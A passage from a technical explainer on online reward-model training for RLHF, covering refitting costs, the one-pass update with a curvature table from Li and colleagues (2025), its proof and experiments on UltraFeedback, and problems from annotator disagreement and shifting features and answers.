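The last row of the table shows a drawback. If everyone makes the same choice, no finite gap fits best, because a larger gap always makes the observed choices more probable. In the example, the gap would reach about 4.6 after 100 identical choices and 6.9 after 1,000. Programmers therefore limit the size of the weights or add a penalty for large ones.

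A comparison also can't determine the overall level of the rewards. Any feature with the same value for both answers cancels out of d, so adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the loss. The baseline V(s) from the advantage account cancels in the same way.

When annotators rate single answers on a scale, the squared error still applies. UltraFeedback contains ratings of this kind for four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, although the language model GPT-4 gave the ratings rather than people. Researchers often train reward models on a version that turns these ratings into comparisons. It treats the answer with the highest overall score as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected, which discards the size of the difference between their scores.

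### Refitting in rounds

Unlike a Tetris trainer, text annotators don't usually wait for a visible response to each choice, so programmers can collect many comparisons before they update anything. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) describes the standard loop for training while new labels come in. In each round, programmers fit the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. They then update the language model to earn more predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, typically the version before this training. Finally, they sample pairs of answers from the updated model, have people choose between them, and add the choices to the dataset.

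Each refit on all the comparisons collected so far takes longer than the last. If a project collects 30 rounds of 1,000 comparisons and makes one pass over the data after each round, it processes 1,000 comparisons, then 2,000, and so on up to 30,000, for a total of 465,000. Using each comparison only once would mean processing 30,000. Refitting after every comparison, with one pass each time, would mean processing about 450 million.

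One pass over the data isn't enough either, because the logistic loss, unlike the squared error, has no formula for its minimum. A program has to approach the minimum step by step. According to *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), refitting after t comparisons takes on the order of t log t gradient calculations. Each pass takes t calculations, and the number of passes grows with log t because the error from stopping early should shrink as the data grow.

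The computation needed for refitting depends on which weights the program changes. Researchers often build the reward model from a trained language model by removing its last layer, using that layer's inputs as features and learning only a new set of final weights. With 4,096 features and 30,000 stored comparisons, a pass takes roughly 250 million multiplications, or about a quarter of a second on a processor that does a billion a second. Refitting once a round then takes little time if the program has saved the features. Refitting after every choice would take about an hour in total, even if each refit made only one pass. If training also changes the earlier layers, the program has to run the whole network on every stored answer again, which takes substantial computation even if it refits only once a round.

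Both 2025 papers name Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama language models as systems that benefited from this kind of online training. The publications they cite, from 2022 to 2024, support the claim that these companies collected comparisons repeatedly during training. Those publications don't show how the companies update their reward models now, how many old comparisons they keep, or whether either uses one-sample updates on choices from a live product.

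### The one-pass update

Li and colleagues propose a method that uses each comparison once and then discards it, but makes better use of it than the plain gradient step does. Besides the weights, the program keeps a table H with m rows and m columns. It starts with w = 0 and with a positive number λ in every diagonal entry of H and zeros elsewhere. For each new comparison, let p = σ(w·d) be the probability that the model gives to the actual choice. The program then does the following:

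1. It adds the curvature of the new loss to a temporary copy of the table: H̃ = H + ηp(1 − p)ddᵀ. Here η is a constant step size, and ddᵀ is the table whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢdⱼ.
2. It updates the weights: w ← w + η(1 − p)H̃⁻¹d.
3. If w is now longer than a limit B, it replaces w with the nearest vector within the limit, measuring distance with H̃.
4. It recalculates p with the new weights and makes the permanent addition H ← H + p(1 − p)ddᵀ.

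The second step is the one-sample update with ηH̃⁻¹ in place of α. Like the table P in recursive least squares, H̃⁻¹ shortens the step in directions where past labels already provide a lot of information.

With λ = 1, η = 1 and d = (1, −1), the first comparison moves the weights by 0.33d. If 100 annotators then judge pairs with this same difference and split evenly, p stays near 0.5 and each vote adds about 0.25ddᵀ to H. The next such vote then moves the weights by only 0.01d. A first comparison with d = (1, 1), which nobody has tested yet, would still move them by 0.33d. Plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate would take equally long steps in both cases.

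The factor p(1 − p) measures how much information a comparison can provide. It is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w·d and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. At p = 0.99 it is about 0.01, so a choice the model was already almost sure of provides little information. Recursive least squares has no such factor. It can reproduce a full refit exactly because the curvature of the squared error does not depend on the weights. The curvature of the logistic loss changes with the weights, so H, which was computed at earlier weights, only approximates the curvature of the past losses.

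The temporary addition in the first step accounts for how the slope of the new loss changes as the weights move. A plain gradient step uses only the slope at the current weights. An earlier method by Louis Faury and colleagues avoided this problem by minimizing the exact new loss plus a penalty, based on H, for moving away from the old weights. That requires a short search for every comparison, and the length of the search grows with log t. Li and colleagues replace the new loss with a quadratic approximation whose minimum has a formula, so the work per comparison stays constant.

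The one-pass method's memory use also stays constant, but the table takes up as much space as the feature differences of m comparisons. For a dataset with fewer than m comparisons, storing everything takes less memory.

### The guarantee

Li and colleagues assume that the features are fixed and limited in length, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with some constant weights w*. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds after every comparison:

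√((w* − w)ᵀH(w* − w)) ≤ β

where β is of the order of √m (log(t/δ))². The left side is the distance between the learned and the right weights, measured with H. Since β grows slowly and H grows with every informative comparison, the possible error shrinks in the directions that people's choices have tested. With a single feature and evenly balanced choices, it falls roughly as 1/√t, as it does for an average. There is no noise floor, unlike with a constant learning rate. But the steps shrink for the same reason as in the 1/k rule, so the method would be slow to follow annotators whose standards changed, and the proof doesn't cover them.

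Li and colleagues find that this bound is smaller than earlier bounds for maximum-likelihood refitting by a factor of at least √κ, where κ is the largest value that 1/(p(1 − p)) can take. They measured κ at about 172 during their training, which would make √κ about 13. Both are upper bounds, and refitting may do much better than its bound, so the comparison doesn't show that one-pass updates are more accurate than refitting.

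The bounds are also of little use for a project of realistic size. Li and colleagues show that when the program picks the comparisons itself, the average reward lost by following the learned model is at most of the order of m√(κ/T) after T comparisons. For m = 4,096 features, T = 6,400 comparisons and κ = 172, that expression is about 670, ignoring constants and logarithms. This κ corresponds to reward gaps of about 5, so the bound is far larger than any possible loss.

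The settings in the proof would also be unusable. The proof requires λ = 84√2 η(mL² + BL³), where L is the greatest length of a feature vector. If L and B are both 1, η is about 2.3 and λ is about 1.1 million. The weights would move by at most about 0.06 in 30,000 comparisons, although w* may have a length of 1. In their experiments, Li and colleagues use a damping constant of 0.8 instead.

### Avoiding the table

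Updating H̃⁻¹ takes m² multiplications per comparison, about as many as recursive least squares. This is infeasible for a network with billions of adjustable weights, so Li and colleagues use an approximation in which the number of multiplications grows only in proportion to m.

The program only needs the vector v that solves H̃v = g, where g is the gradient, so it doesn't have to compute the inverse. It finds v with the conjugate gradient method. Starting from v = 0, the method moves v along g by the distance that brings it closest to the solution, then calculates the remaining error and moves v in a new direction that doesn't undo the progress of the previous step. Each step requires multiplying the curvature table by a vector. For a single comparison, that product is p(1 − p)(d·v)d, which the program can calculate without writing out the table. For a neural network, it gets the same kind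 of product by differentiating the loss twice. Li and colleagues stop after three steps, or sooner if the remaining error is small.

They also replace the stored table. The program uses only the curvature of the current loss and adds λₜv to the product, where the damping λₜ increases during training up to 0.8. The rising damping stands in for the curvature that H would have accumulated. For a single comparison and a linear model, the equation then has a simple solution, and the update becomes

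w ← w + η(1 − p)d / (λₜ + p(1 − p)‖d‖²)

This step points in the same direction as a plain gradient descent step. It resembles the normalised update from the one-feature stream, and its length depends on the size of d and on how confident the model's prediction was. A batch of eight comparisons can redistribute the step among their eight differences, but the program keeps no record of which directions thousands of earlier comparisons have already determined. The proof relies on that record, so it doesn't apply to the version that Li and colleagues ran.

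Keeping the table would have been feasible for the last layer alone. It would have a row and a column for each of the 4,096 features, and multiplying it by a vector once for each of 6,400 comparisons takes less than two minutes at a billion multiplications a second. Testing the exact update against the approximation would show how much the table helps.

### One pass against refitting

Li and colleagues took their features from the last layer of two language models, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the experiment for which they report both accuracy and training time, each method learned from 6,400 UltraFeedback comparisons, either drawn at random or selected for being informative. Accuracy is the percentage of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gave the preferred answer the higher reward.

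| Method | Selection | Llama: accuracy (%) | Llama: time (s) | Qwen: accuracy (%) | Qwen: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Random | 69.51 ± 0.5 | 4,876 | 67.36 ± 0.5 | 4,653 |
| Maximum likelihood | Active | 69.82 ± 0.4 | 4,982 | 67.25 ± 0.4 | 4,701 |
| One-pass | Random | 68.97 ± 0.6 | 1,456 | 66.80 ± 0.5 | 1,312 |
| One-pass | Active | 70.43 ± 0.3 | 1,489 | 67.11 ± 0.5 | 1,325 |

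The rows with random selection give the most direct comparison of the update rules. In them, the one-pass method took about 70% less time and was about half a percentage point less accurate with both models. That difference is about as large as the stated margins, so it may be due to chance, but one would expect a method that uses each comparison only once to be less accurate. The best result in the table, 70.43% for Llama, came from one-pass updates with active selection, but Qwen showed no similar gain.

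The time saving is real but hard to interpret. The program used batches of eight and made 800 updates. A full refit after each batch, even with only one pass per refit, would have processed about 400 times as many comparisons as a single pass, but the measured times differ by a factor of only 3.3 to 3.5. Either fixed overhead, such as running the language model to get the features, took up most of both times, or the baseline did much less refitting than in the theoretical comparison.

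In a larger test with 30,000 random comparisons, the one-pass method reached a lower loss sooner than the baseline and was more accurate on held-out data. The results were similar for both language models on UltraFeedback and for Llama on Mixture2, a collection of several preference datasets. An exact maximum-likelihood fit has the lowest possible training loss by definition, so the baseline, which used stochastic gradient descent, can't have finished fitting. The comparison is therefore partly between two optimizers. When Li and colleagues added Adam to both methods, the gap narrowed. They think this is because Adam already uses some information about curvature.

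These results make one-pass updates a reasonable choice when comparisons arrive continuously and the program can't store them, for example on a phone. They don't show that one-pass updates are more accurate than a refit run to completion. Because GPT-4's scores determined every UltraFeedback label, the accuracies in the table don't measure how well either method learns from human comparisons.

### Annotators who disagree

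A Tetris agent has one trainer, while a language model may learn from hundreds of annotators. If 70% of them prefer the first of two answers and 30% prefer the second, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a 0.7 probability that the first is preferred, which corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The gap then measures how the group is divided, not how strongly any annotator prefers an answer.

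With a constant learning rate, the prediction never settles there. Suppose again that the feature difference is (1, −1) and α is 0.5. From a gap of 0.85, one vote for the minority's answer lowers the gap to 0.15, and a second lowers it to −0.39, which reverses the ranking. At α = 0.05, reversing it would take 15 such votes in a row. Disagreement between annotators therefore acts like label noise and calls for a lower learning rate, even if every annotator is consistent.

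The order of the votes also matters. If one annotator chooses the first answer 100 times and another then chooses the second answer 100 times, a refit on all 200 choices gives a gap of zero. The one-sample learner with α = 0.5 builds up a gap of 4.6 during the first annotator's turn and loses it within six of the second annotator's votes, just as it would if the first annotator had changed their mind. Programmers who collect comparisons in rounds can prevent this by shuffling each round before the updates, which isn't possible with a live stream.

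Shuffling doesn't help if the annotators want different things. If half of them prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, a single linear model learns a weight of about zero for length, which suits neither group. With a split of 70 to 30, the weight favours the majority, and maximizing the predicted reward doesn't require a language model to give the minority's preferred answer 30% of the time. Adding a feature for the annotator to both answers has no effect, because it cancels out of d. The model needs features that combine the annotator with a property of the answer, such as a separate length feature for each group, and each of these requires more labels.

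### When the features move

The one-pass proof assumes that each answer has a fixed feature vector. When training changes the whole network, the same answer's features change from one update to the next. If a feature doubles in size, the right weight for it halves, and the curvature contributed by past comparisons should quadruple. Refitting recomputes both by running the new network on the stored answers. A one-pass learner has discarded those answers, so H is still based on the old features.

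Li and colleagues name features that change during training as an open problem for their theory. When they updated every weight of a smaller reward model, Llama-3.2-1B, their method performed about as well as maximum likelihood. This is encouraging for the damped version, which has no table to go out of date. But a network that learns from each comparison only once may still forget earlier ones as new updates interfere, as in Deep TAMER, and replaying old comparisons would require storing them after all.

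### When the answers change

The language model also determines what people compare. Early in training, a typical pair may contain one sensible answer and one poor one. Later, both may be sensible, and the choice depends on details that the early comparisons never tested. Even if annotators' standards stay the same, the feature differences in the stream change, and a reward model accurate on the old pairs may rank the new ones badly. In the one-pass guarantee for data that the program doesn't choose, the loss in reward depends on how well the comparisons cover the features of the best answers.

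Some pairs may never come up. If the language model hardly ever produces the best answer to a prompt, no annotator can prefer it. One proposed remedy is a bonus that raises the predicted reward in unexplored regions. Li, Oh and Li prove that with the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model, a common form of this bonus has no effect on the resulting language model. They propose a different bonus that favours answers the reference model rarely gives, and report that it generally improves on ordinary sampling.

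One-sided choices also provide little information. When the reward gap R is large, the factor p(1 − p) is close to e^(−R), so the information in each comparison falls exponentially as the gap grows. A pair with p = 0.99 provides about a twenty-fifth as much information as an evenly matched pair. According to *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, the number of samples that existing online methods need grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and this problem is worst on questions with an objectively correct answer. The paper gives an algorithm whose sample requirement grows only polynomially with that range.

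The exact one-pass method could use its table to choose useful pairs. The quantity √(dᵀH⁻¹d) is large when past comparisons give little information about the difference d. After the 100 split votes in the earlier example, it is about 0.2 for (1, −1) and 1.4 for (1, 1), so the program would select a pair with difference (1, 1) next. In the UltraFeedback experiments, Li and colleagues skipped this calculation and paired the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. These answers tend to have very different features, but the model's prediction of which one will win is also closest to certain. This conflict could explain why active selection brought no clear benefit for Qwen.

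Li and colleagues use another rule when real users would see the answers, since users don't want a deliberately bad one. The program pairs the answer that has the highest predicted reward with another from near the top of the ranking. To test this, they split a set of prompts into 20 parts. For each part, a small language model wrote 64 answers to choose from, and the new comparisons then updated both the reward model and the language model. Their rule earned more total reward than picking a random pair, the best two answers, or the best and the worst. With the same rule for picking answers, one-pass updates and maximum likelihood performed about equally well.

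This test includes the shift in answers that a live system would produce. However, the judge was a fixed reward model with 8 billion weights, so the standard for judging answers stayed the same throughout. With human judges, a drop in accuracy could come from new answers or from people coming to expect more, and the test would have to separate the two.
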